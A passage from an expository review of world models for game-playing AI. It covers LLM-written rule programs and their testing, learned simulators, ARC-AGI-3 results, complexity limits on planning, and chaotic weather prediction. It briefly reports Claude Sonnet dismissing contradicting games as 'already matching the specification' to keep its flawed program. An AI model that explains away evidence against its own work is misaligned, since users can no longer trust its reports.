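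Writing the program for Connect Four took two language model calls on average, and backgammon took 17. MCTS then searches the finished program with 1,000 simulations per move. It evaluates each new leaf by averaging the results of ten random games played from it, instead of using a neural network.

The language model can also write a value function to replace these random games. The system has no correct values to test it against, so it generates several candidates, has them play each other inside the code world model, and keeps the winner. This improved play in only two of the ten games that Lehrach and colleagues tried.

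### Inferring what a player cannot see

When a game has hidden information, the search also needs plausible guesses about it. The language model writes an inference function that takes what one player has seen and done and returns a complete history that could have led there, including the deal and the opponent's moves. To test the function, the system runs that history through the code world model and checks that the player's observations match. This test shows that a history is possible but not that it is likely, so a poker function that always gave the opponent a weak hand could pass.

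In the easier version of the task, which Lehrach and colleagues call "open deck", the five recorded games include all the hidden cards. In the "closed deck" version, they include only what one player saw and did, so the system has no true hidden states to check the program's against. The inference function turns the player's observations into a possible history, and the system can only check whether the program turns that history back into the same observations. An invented set of hidden states could also pass this test, so the method relies on the written description to keep the program close to the real game.

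### Ten games against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Lehrach and colleagues invented four of their ten games so that the language model could not have seen code for them. They compared each program with the true game on 10,000 moves from newly played games, then played 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves. For games with hidden information, the results here are from the open deck setting.

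| Game | Moves predicted correctly | Result against Gemini | Gemini's forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 200 wins | 200 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw | 0 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 100% | 200 wins | 189 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 100% | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws | 16 |
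| Hand of war (new, hidden information) | 98% | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws | 16 |
| Bargaining (hidden information) | 98% | higher average payoff | 1 |
| Leduc poker (hidden information) | 99.8% | higher average payoff, but very variable | 0 |
| Gin rummy (hidden information) | 75% | higher average payoff | 199 |

The code world models matched or beat Gemini in every game except Hand of war. But the players did not receive a list of legal moves, and a player that tried an illegal move forfeited the game. Nearly all the wins in backgammon, generalized chess and gin rummy were forfeits by Gemini. These wins show that a program of the rules prevents illegal moves, but not that search found better ones. Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence of stronger play.

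A second opponent used the same search with the true rules. The code world model roughly matched it in Connect Four, with 97 wins to 103, and in generalized chess, with 67 wins, 60 losses and 73 draws. It did better in generalized tic-tac-toe, probably because it also had a value function there. In backgammon it won only 15 of 200 games. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two players as similarly good in all the games without hidden information, which does not fit the backgammon result. The backgammon program predicted 99.9% of moves correctly, so its losses might come from rare errors in important situations.

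Gin rummy was the clearest failure. After 500 calls, the program still got a quarter of the test moves wrong, and it forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's scoring, which has several stages with special cases. In Hand of war, 50 of the program's 118 losses to Gemini were forfeits.

Closed-deck learning made the inference functions less accurate. In Bargaining, the share of new observations they could explain fell from 100% to 67%. Play declined less, and in Hand of war it improved to 95 wins and 67 losses. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the language model wrote a simpler program when it did not have to match the recorded hidden states. In gin rummy, the closed-deck program forfeited more than half its games against Gemini and nearly all against the other two opponents, one of which moved at random.

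### A program that passes its tests and loses

A code world model is tested on randomly played games, but a planner using the model does not play at random. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) looked for a rule that random players seldom trigger but skilled players often do.

The experiment used a version of generalized chess on a 5×5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added one rule: if both generals survive for 100 turns, the player with more pieces wins instead of the game ending in a draw. This rule decided 2.5% of random games, but games between two planners lasted the full 100 turns 43% of the time in one measurement and 28% in another.

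To measure how much missing the new rule affects play, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program of the original game in place of one written by a language model. The program lacked the new rule but was otherwise correct. Such a program passes every test unless a test game ends under the new rule, and this one was right about more than 98% of the states its planner visited. The planner using this program scored 0.404 over 2,400 games against a planner with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both planners had the true rules, the score was 0.495, so missing the rule lowered the score by 0.091.

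Programs that a language model wrote did worse. GPT-5.4-mini produced 20 programs from a description without the new rule, and nine of them passed their tests. The tests for those nine included no game that ended under the missing rule. The nine programs scored 0.345 on average, perhaps because they had other small errors. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

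The problem did not show in the 98% figure because the program was wrong about fewer than 1% of the states it encountered, but those states decided games.

Smaller games did not have this problem. Aguilar Martín took a tic-tac-toe program that had passed its tests, checked it against all 5,478 reachable positions, and found no error that could affect a search. In Connect Four, invented rules that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games, so 40 test games would almost certainly include a game decided by such a rule.

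### The chance of missing a rule

Let *r* be the share of random games in which the rule comes into play. Aguilar Martín calls this the rule's rarity, although a rarer rule has a lower *r*. One random game fails to trigger the rule with probability 1 − *r*. The test games are independent, so all *N* of them fail to trigger it with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ. In that case a program without the rule can pass, and its planner then pays the play cost. The expected loss is therefore

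danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ.

A rule that decides 2.5% of random games has a 36% chance (0.975⁴⁰) of being missed in 40 test games and an 8% chance (0.975¹⁰⁰) in 100. If missing the rule worsens play by 0.091, the expected loss is 0.033 with 40 games and 0.007 with 100. Getting the chance of a miss below 1% takes 182 games, or about 4,600 for a rule that decides one random game in a thousand. Lehrach and colleagues used only five recorded games, which would miss the 2.5% rule 88% of the time, so their method depends heavily on the written description being complete.

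Changing the turn limit makes the rule more or less common in random play:

| Turn limit | Random games the rule decides | Chance that 40 test games miss it | Danger at a play cost of 0.091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 60 | 11% | 1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 0.033 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 0.070 |

The last column assumes that the play cost does not change with the limit. Aguilar Martín found some support for this. When the limit rose from 30 to 100 turns, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of planners' games that did so stayed between 18% and 28%.

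When a planner searches with a faulty program instead of the true rules, the average score it loses can't exceed the probability that the search uses the faulty part of the program during a game. Suppose each game is played twice with the same random numbers, once with the true rules in the planner's search and once with the faulty program. The two games are identical until the search queries a position where the program is wrong. If that never happens, they end the same way. If it does, their results can differ by at most one point. This is a reason to measure a model's accuracy on the positions a search queries, which random test games may seldom contain.

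The formula covers only rules that the test games miss, so it leaves out the added risk that a language model may fail to write a rule whose effects appear in the tests.

### Stated rules and missing rules

If no recorded game triggers a rule, a program with the rule and one without it give the same output on all the data, so no learning method can choose between them from that data alone. When the data does show the rule's effects, a learner could in principle infer the rule, and Aguilar Martín tested whether language models do.

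In the first set of tests, the models received examples of the missing rule in several forms, including 54 moves from real games in which the rule decided the result. None of the resulting programs contained the rule. With the real examples, the smaller and larger models' programs both stalled at passing 96% of the tests. A set of 120 artificial examples did more harm than good, leaving the larger model's program with under 1% of its predictions right. But when the description stated the rule, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

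Aguilar Martín then ran the whole process 120 times with two model sizes, starting from between 40 and 200 games and adding new ones at each repair. All 120 programs lacked the rule. This was partly due to a flaw in the experiment, as the error messages were cut short and seldom showed the correct result. Aguilar Martín fixed the messages and ran 12 more attempts, which all failed too. In nine of these, the model repaired everything except the missing rule.

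Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules they are given into code but do not infer missing ones. One explanation is that they rely more on the description than on the data. In a small trial, another model, Claude Sonnet, considered the games that contradicted its program and decided that scoring them as draws "already matched the specification". But even without the description, none of the five programs for the 5×5 game or the five for Trike, a less familiar board game, passed their tests.

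These experiments used mainly the GPT-5.4 family, and Aguilar Martín treats the extension to all language models as a conjecture.

### Testing on skilled play

Aguilar Martín recommends testing a program on games between skilled players, or directly measuring how well a planner plays with it. In the 5×5 game, adding games from a planner lowered the test score below 100%, which revealed a problem.

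In a second game, Beacon, a few games between skilled players may be enough. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and must make eight correct moves to survive. The correct moves depend on the type, so anyone watching can work out the type from the moves. The survivors then guess each other's type. Two players who know the game always reach this guessing stage, but two players who move at random reach it on average once in 65,536 games.

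Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function for Beacon that was wrong only at the final guess. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but a planner using it lost all 1,200 games against a planner with the correct function. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with one played skillfully exposed the error.

The skilled game came from a planner that already had the true rules, and someone who needs a code world model may not have them. Tests could instead use records of expert play or games that the faulty program plays in the real environment, although the program's errors might keep it away from the situations that would reveal them. Even when such tests reveal an error, someone may still have to work out the missing rule and add it to the description.

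### Language models that predict the next position

A language model can also act as the simulator by predicting the next position directly instead of writing a program. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on games written as text. Given a chess position and a move, it outputs the new position, the legal replies and each reply's estimated chance of winning. One call to the model replaces both the simulator and the value function in MCTS, so the search needs no chess engine.

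| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2,923 | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| 500 | 3,131 | 3 minutes |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 12 minutes |

The ratings come from games against Stockfish at different strengths, with Stockfish rated for fast chess. At full strength, Stockfish was rated 3,474. The language model's search is far too slow for fast chess, so its ratings are not directly comparable with people's, but they show that search inside the model improved its play.

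When Schultz and colleagues tested the predictions directly, the model gave the correct next position in practically every case for positions from chess puzzles, and in 99.6% of cases for randomly generated boards unlike any in real games. If each step had an independent 0.4% chance of error, 15% of 40-move lines would contain at least one error. The search discards answers in the wrong format, but it cannot detect a well-formed answer that is wrong.

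Unlike the language model, a code world model with a wrong rule for castling will make the same error whenever that case comes up, but a person can read the code and correct it. Code is also far faster than the language model, which took over a third of a second per simulation. AlphaZero, with exact rules and a much smaller network, examined about 60,000 positions a second.

The two methods also need very different amounts of data. Lehrach and colleagues used a description of the rules and five example games, although Gemini's training had already covered programming and many games. Schultz and colleagues used 3.1 billion chess positions with Stockfish's values for the moves, so their model, like Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, learned from a program that searches with exact rules. For Hex, they had not trained the model well enough to track the board, so they used a game engine instead.

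Schultz and colleagues also trained a version of their model to write out a small search tree as text and choose a move from it in a single call. It played better with larger trees, so a language model can do the search as well.

### Games without stated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests inference more directly. An agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Every leading model tested at its March 2026 launch scored below 1%.

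GPT-5.5, a later model from the family that Aguilar Martín tested, scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. That is consistent with the finding that these models could not infer missing rules. But GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100%, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. Tufa Labs won a separate contest for systems that run offline with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

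According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard set-up carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the other preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to this software around the model. Neither set-up supplies the rules, so the model has to infer them.

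ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described the unfamiliar games as compact logical rules in its own shorthand. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Other systems write the rules as code, much as Lehrach and colleagues' system does, but they start without a description of the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists baseline1, an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it, and plans with it. It scored 99.0% on the public games for $400. Another entry, OPINE-World, has one agent play while a second rewrites the game program and looks for cases where it fails. It scored 78.4%.

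These results show that newer language models can infer rules from play, so the finding on inference does not hold for language models in general. The risk of missing a rare rule remains. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can choose actions to test a guess, and it usually has to encounter the rules that matter in a level to finish it. But Aguilar Martín's models worked from recorded random games, and even a stronger model cannot learn a rule from games that never trigger it.

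The ARC-AGI-3 games also have no written description that could mislead the agent, whereas Aguilar Martín's models were given one that left out a rule. Marcus, a long-standing advocate of symbolic world models, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but wrote that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. Repeating Aguilar Martín's repair tests with GPT-6.2 Astra would show whether the model corrects an incomplete description when the recorded games contradict it.

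## Whether learning the model only moves the intractability

A program that searches with a set of rules still faces a tree too large to search completely, whether the rules come from a programmer, a language model or a neural network. The claim that learning a model only moves the intractability can mean that computation moves from the moment of choice to training, that learning the model takes more data than anyone can collect, or that some facts are impossible to predict with any amount of data or computation. Each of these happens in some domains, but exact rules would not always help.

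### Exact play on larger boards

Computer scientists study chess and Go on *n* by *n* boards to see how the computation grows with the size of the game. The task is to decide who wins from a given position if both sides play perfectly. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete for chess, and Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. This means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time, so any method that always solves it exactly must take exponential time on some positions. Unlike most hardness results, this one does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

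The proofs depend on details of the rules. The chess proof leaves out the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Robson's proof covers versions of Go that forbid only immediate repetition, whereas the Tromp–Taylor rules that programs use forbid repeating any earlier position.

Both theorems assume that the solver already has the exact rules, so the difficulty they describe is in planning, and a program that had learned the rules perfectly would still face all of it. But the theorems describe how the required computation grows with board size, so they set no minimum for a fixed size such as 8×8. They also concern perfect play in the hardest positions, which AlphaZero and MuZero do not attempt. Finding the true winner of a random position on a full-size Go board may be infeasible for any computer, but a program can win without doing so because its opponents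 cannot do it either.

### What a perfect simulator leaves to do

Playing well can also take a lot of computation for a program that has only a perfect simulator. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) studied a planner with no policy network or value function in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. The planner can only give the simulator a state and an action and receive a reward and a next state, which the simulator draws at random if chance is involved.

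The algorithm searches a small random sample of the tree. From the current state, it tries each of *k* actions *C* times, then does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of *H*. It then works back up the tree, averaging the *C* results for each action at each state and keeping the highest average as the state's value. At the root, it chooses the action with the highest average.

The computation needed for planning does not depend on how many states the world has. The planner needs only the average value of the states that might come next, and a random sample estimates an average about as well for infinitely many states as for a thousand. Pollsters likewise don't need a bigger sample for a large country than for a small one. How far ahead the planner must search does not depend on the number of states either, because discounting makes distant rewards too small to matter.

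The number of simulator calls does depend on the horizon. It is about (*kC*)ᴴ, so each extra step of depth multiplies it by *kC*. *C* also has to be very large to guarantee a good choice. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of a tenth of the highest possible value, Kearns and colleagues' formula gives a depth of 79 and about 10⁸⁷⁰ calls. The formula is conservative, and sampling less at deeper levels reduces the number of calls to roughly its square root, but 10⁴³⁵ calls would still be impossible.

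No algorithm can avoid exponential growth in every case. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which every state offers two actions and the only reward is at one random leaf. The simulator's output at other states doesn't indicate where the reward is, so the planner has to try a large share of the leaves.

| Depth | Leaves where the reward could be | Leaves in a sparse-sampling tree with two actions and three samples of each |
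|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 million |
| 20 | 1 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10³¹ |

Gao and colleagues' limit on searches without informative scores follows from the same idea.

A planner does better with guidance on where to search. Kearns and colleagues point out that an estimated value function can replace the zeros their algorithm assigns to the leaves, and AlphaZero's network provides such an estimate. The network's policy prior also helps, because the network has learned from millions of training games which moves are worth searching.

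The computation therefore moves from the moment of choice to training. But this happens in AlphaZero, which has the exact rules, as much as in MuZero, so learning the model is not the cause. Total computation can also fall, because a program trains once and uses the result in every later game. Jones found that ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search per move, which saves computation overall for a program that will make millions of moves. Training helps only if positions have something in common, so it would not help if the hidden reward moved to a new random leaf in every game.

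### Worlds that a program can run but not learn

A learned model can fail even where planning is trivial. Suppose a game shows the player a random string of 128 zeros and ones, and the player must answer 0 or 1. The game computes the right answer from the string with a cipher and a secret 128-bit key. A planner with the simulator needs two calls, one for each answer, to see which one wins. A planner that has to learn the game from examples would do no better than guessing on new strings.

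More data would not solve the problem. Each example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so a few more than 128 examples are enough in principle to identify the right one. But there are 2¹²⁸ keys, and a machine testing 10¹⁸ of them a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. Nobody knows a practical way to find the key of a good cipher, although nobody has proved that none exists.

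In the tree with the hidden reward, a learner could work out in minutes how the two actions behave, but planning takes exponential time. In the cipher game, planning takes two calls, but learning the model is infeasible. Learning a model and planning with it are therefore separate difficulties, and a domain can have both, either or neither. Replacing exact rules with a learned model can introduce an intractable problem.

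*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) studies a learner that sees complicated observations, such as images, that come from a small number of hidden states. The learner has to find the decoder, the function that recovers the hidden state from each observation. The number of episodes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders, which is manageable. Without further assumptions, however, the computing time grows with the number of candidates itself, and there are exponentially many candidates even when the decoders are small neural networks.

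Prediction with neural networks works well in practice despite such results, so Golowich and colleagues asked whether a learner that predicts well can also explore well. They begin with a two-step game whose hidden state is 0 or 1. Each observation contains a random string, an encrypted copy of the hidden state and one extra bit. The game computes this bit by adding the hidden state, a secret function of the string, and so much noise that the result is nearly a coin toss. After seeing one observation, the player chooses 0 or 1, and the game adds that choice to the hidden state, with 1 plus 1 giving 0. The player then sees a second observation. To reach state 0 every time, the player has to work out the hidden state.

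In the matching prediction task, each observation comes with a rough label for its hidden state, which the learner can subtract to study the secret function. The game has no labels, so the player can cancel the hidden state only by comparing the two observations in an episode, which combines their noise. If the noise leaves the extra bit correct 51% of the time, the combined bit is correct only 50.02% of the time.

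Golowich and colleagues assume that the time needed to learn the secret function grows faster than any polynomial as the noise approaches pure chance, a variant of a common assumption in cryptography. Under this assumption, exploration is harder than prediction. The two-step game shows this only for a player who must reach state 0 almost every time, since acting at random already succeeds half the time. Their full proof uses longer games in which random actions seldom reach the important states. Under another cryptographic assumption, they also prove that in some worlds no efficient learner can find a good policy even with an accurate prediction tool, because the learner cannot produce labels that would make the tool useful.

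These worlds are artificial, and Golowich and colleagues list cases in which good prediction is enough. One is when every action has a fixed result, as in chess and Go. Another is when the learner starts with data that covers all the relevant situations. Records of human play, such as the Minecraft recordings behind Dreamer 4, provide some of this coverage. The results still explain why a program can predict its training data well yet fail to discover a better way to act.

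### A case where learning is provably feasible

For some systems, theorists can prove that learning a model in MuZero's style works. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, studied a classic engineering problem. The state changes in proportion to its current value and to the controls, with random noise, and the controller sees only noisy measurements. The cost grows with the squares of the state and the controls. Keeping a building's rooms near a set temperature without using too much heat is roughly this kind of problem.

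The program first applies random controls and records the measurements and costs. It fits a formula that predicts the total cost over the next several steps from the recent history, extracts a latent state from that formula, and learns how the state changes. One version predicts the next latent state directly, while the other, like MuZero, learns the change only by predicting future costs. Standard equations then give the best controls for the learned model. Tian and colleagues prove that both versions find a nearly optimal controller from a finite amount of data, which can come from a single continuous run.

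They also found a possible weakness in learning from costs alone. Rotating the latent state doesn't change the costs, so a model trained to predict one step ahead may describe the same situation in different coordinates before and after the step. They suggest predicting several steps ahead or aligning the coordinates separately.

The proof relies on conditions that Go and most robot tasks do not meet. The system must be stable, meaning that disturbances die out over time. The controls must be able to influence every part of the state, and the costs must eventually reflect every part of it. Random controls then explore well enough, and planning in the finished model takes little computation because the equations are linear. The result disproves the idea that learning a model always hides an intractable problem, but it covers a domain where planning was already tractable.

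### Whether an agent can do without a model

A model-free program may not avoid the difficulty of learning an accurate model. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did not search with a model during play. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals has learned a model, whether or not its designers built one in, in the sense that someone could work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

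Suppose a box moves 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. An experimenter lets the robot succeed either by pressing a left button and then having the box move at most *k* times in the next 100 pushes, or by pressing a right button and having it move more than *k* times. A competent robot presses left when *k* is well above 30 and right when *k* is well below 30, so the experimenter can estimate the probability that a push moves the box by finding the value of *k* at which the robot switches.

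The accuracy of the estimate depends on the agent's ability. Let *n* be the number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence, and suppose that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, this error bound is about 0.07 when *n* is 101 and 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. Agents with longer horizons must therefore have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain such a model. In a test environment with 20 states and five actions, their method recovered the probabilities well even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

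The original theorem covers agents that see the full state and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to those that randomise, although randomising makes the recovered model less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than Richens and colleagues required.

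Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. In a world like the cipher game, no design could avoid this difficulty, and people would do no better than programs. The theorem does not settle whether learning a model of the real world is intractable. Richens and colleagues treat that as a separate question, which depends on how complex and unpredictable the world is.

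The requirement is also much weaker for a program with one goal. MuZero only has to win at Go or score points in one Atari game, so it can use a value-equivalent model that leaves out most of what a general agent would need. Even a general agent with a finite horizon can be wrong about rare events, because the formula's error bound can be many times larger than a small probability. Aguilar Martín's planners lost games because their model was wrong about a rule that random play seldom triggered.

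### Chaos and the weather

Some predictions fail for reasons unrelated to learning. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they change the outcome. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Predicting each further bounce would require measuring the ball's starting position about five times as precisely.

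An exact simulator of the table would not remove this limit, because nobody could give it the exact starting position. A chess program starts from the exact position, so its predictions stay accurate at any depth. Exact rules are therefore more useful in board games than in a chaotic system.

Weather forecasting is a good test because it has both an approximate simulator, based on physics, and learned models. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures while using orders of magnitude less computation. A typical learned model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state 6 to 24 hours later, then repeats the process on its own output.

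The learned weather models also train on only about 40 years of records, whereas an earlier theoretical estimate was that forecasting from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of them. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely matched the present one, and the whole atmosphere almost never repeats itself. A neural network instead learns a smooth rule for how the weather changes and can apply what it learns in one region to another. The claim that learning a model turns intractability into an impossible demand for data was therefore badly wrong in this case. The 40 years of data did depend on a simulator, though, because meteorologists produce them by combining observations with a physics-based model.

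The learned models also fail to reproduce how quickly small errors grow in the real atmosphere. In a physics-based model, a tiny change in the starting conditions grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Making the change smaller extends the forecast only slightly, because errors at small scales grow fastest. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that in the learned models they tested, tiny changes grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) also found that four recent models that forecast probabilities miss the fast early growth of very small errors.

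Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced this to missing detail in the training data. They used a simplified model of the atmosphere with eight slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at very short intervals reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. The slow-variable networks had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapidly growing errors.

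The same happened with Pangu-Weather, a leading learned model. The version with a 24-hour time step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version behaved more like the real atmosphere but was useful for only 2.0 days. It also had to run 24 times as often to cover the same period, so its errors had more chances to build up, but the results for the simplified atmosphere suggest that missing detail also contributed to the difference. A model can therefore predict better by leaving out detail, much as a value-equivalent model can leave out detail and still plan well.

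*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* recommends stronger physical constraints, while Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that a more realistic model may forecast less accurately. They also suspect that the missing detail may partly explain why learned models do badly on extreme events unlike any in their data. That weakness would matter for planning, because search tends to find unusual situations.

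Learned models have not removed the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, though that limit may be further off than people thought. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, another learned model, to make its forecasts for dates in 2020 match what had happened. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error after ten days and kept some skill for 33 days, compared with the conventional limit of about two weeks.

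The adjustments used the later weather, so these were not real forecasts. Some of the adjustments probably also compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since the same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by only 21%. If GraphCast lacks the butterfly effect, as similar models do, its long range is also weak evidence of how quickly errors grow in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time to use them.

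A limit on prediction does not set an equal limit on planning. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that physical laws would restrict even a system with unlimited computing power. Heninger also concludes from the pinball example that chaos limits a player's skill. One reader objected, in the LessWrong discussion *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, that the calculation leaves out the player, who can check the ball's position before each shot and redirect it with the flippers. In another discussion, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter pointed out that a planner can choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events. MuZero is a modest example, since it replans after every move.

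### How much complexity theory limits AI

The same disagreement appears in a wider debate about whether hard problems will limit advanced AI. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, responds to an argument by Ramez Naam and others. They argue that most interesting problems get steeply harder as they get larger, so a much more intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger ones and would gain little.

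Gwern replies that the theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities and, for 1.9 million cities, a route within 0.05% of the shortest. People can also make a problem easier by changing it, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor for robots to follow. Gwern adds that machines have mastered chess and Go, which are hard in the sense these critics have in mind.

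The essay also argues that small advantages can have large effects. The chess engine Komodo was rated 476 Elo points above Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which implies that it would win about 94% of single games. It would then win 99.8% of five-game matches. (The calculation ignores draws.)

Another essay, *10 quick takes about AGI*, agrees that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. Readers objected, suggesting that any intelligence must eventually search among combinations, whose number grows explosively. They also argued that real-world plans depend on how people will react, which may be too chaotic to compute. The author replied that engineers have designed engines and processors without trying every combination. That reply is fair for engineering but does not address how people react, and Diplomacy programs needed records of human games to predict their opponents.

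Keith Adams gives complexity more weight in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams, who helped start the AI lab FAIR, argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because it has no technical definition. Hardness has one, and it applies to every program, however clever. Adams thinks that natural problems will limit AI systems as they limit people, and that engineers could limit AI systems further with deliberately hard problems, as cryptographers do to protect messages.

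Adams is right that intelligence cannot change a theorem, and the cipher game would defeat any learner if the cipher is sound. But a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in typical cases, so cryptographers have to choose their problems carefully. Gwern notes that spies usually get around encryption by attacking the computers at either end. Adams also admits to having no worked-out way to turn hard problems into safety measures. As far as anyone knows, Go is harder to play perfectly than Adams's examples are to solve, yet programs still beat human players at it. Adams and Gwern accept the same theorems but disagree about how often real-world success requires an exact answer.

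Some problems outside games also have answers that a program can check exactly. One of Adams's examples is finding values that make a logical formula true. Finding them can be very hard, but a program can check a proposed answer quickly and without error. Proof checkers can also test a finished mathematical proof exactly, much as the rules of Go determine who won, but they don't suggest what to try. Freelance work has no such checker. Someone has to judge whether a design or report is good enough, which takes longer and leaves room for disagreement, so a program that practises this work gets slower and less reliable feedback than one that plays Go.
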